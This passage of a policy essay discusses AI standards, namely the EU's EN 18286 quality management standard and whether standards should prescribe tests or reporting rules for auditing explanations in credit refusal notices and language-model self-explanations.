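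The EU is also preparing its own quality management standard, EN 18286, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems or put them into service, and the formal vote on it closed on June 11, 2026. As adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, "quality" in this standard means compliance with the whole AI Act as product safety regulation. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore not a substitute for it.

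### Whether a standard should prescribe a test

The best argument for a standard test is that organisations now define a failed notice for themselves, so applicants and regulators can't compare the organisations' failure rates. A common test would also help smaller lenders, which may not employ anyone able to design an audit, and give buyers something definite to demand from suppliers of explanation software.

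Without such a test, a lender that checks its notices and reports that 2 per cent were faulty may appear less reliable than a competitor that never checked.

The case against specifying one score in a standard is that researchers have not agreed on what to measure. Different scores can favour different explanations of the same decision, and there is even less agreement on how to test written explanations. Specifying one score would give it more authority than the evidence supports.

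Standards also change slowly, and any fixed test encourages companies to tailor their explanations to it. If a standard had prescribed the remove-and-retrain test in 2019, companies might have spent years blurring their explanations to get better scores.

Sceptics of explanation audits could cite the draft European standard's definition of "state of the art". The standard requires providers to take account of the state of the art, but defines it as generally accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental research. Most faithfulness tests for language models would be hard to describe as generally accepted. Changing one input to a scoring model and recording the new score is much less experimental, and the main disagreement is over which replacement value to use.

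The objections therefore apply more strongly to a universal score or pass mark than to a standard procedure for a narrow use, such as refusal notices based on a credit score. The procedure could require auditors to use the safeguards in the lender's audit, such as random samples and a definition of failure fixed in advance, and to publish the number of failures with its range of uncertainty. Regulators could set a pass mark later, once they had comparable results from several lenders.

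For a language model that explains its own decisions, it would be safer to standardise what auditors report before standardising the test itself. Auditors could report the exact model version, the changes they made, the number of repetitions and the results of a control. ISO publishes technical specifications on subjects that are still developing, and one of these, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), already covers methods for evaluating explanation components. A revision of that document would be a better place for reporting rules than ISO/IEC 23894, which has to suit every kind of AI and every kind of risk.
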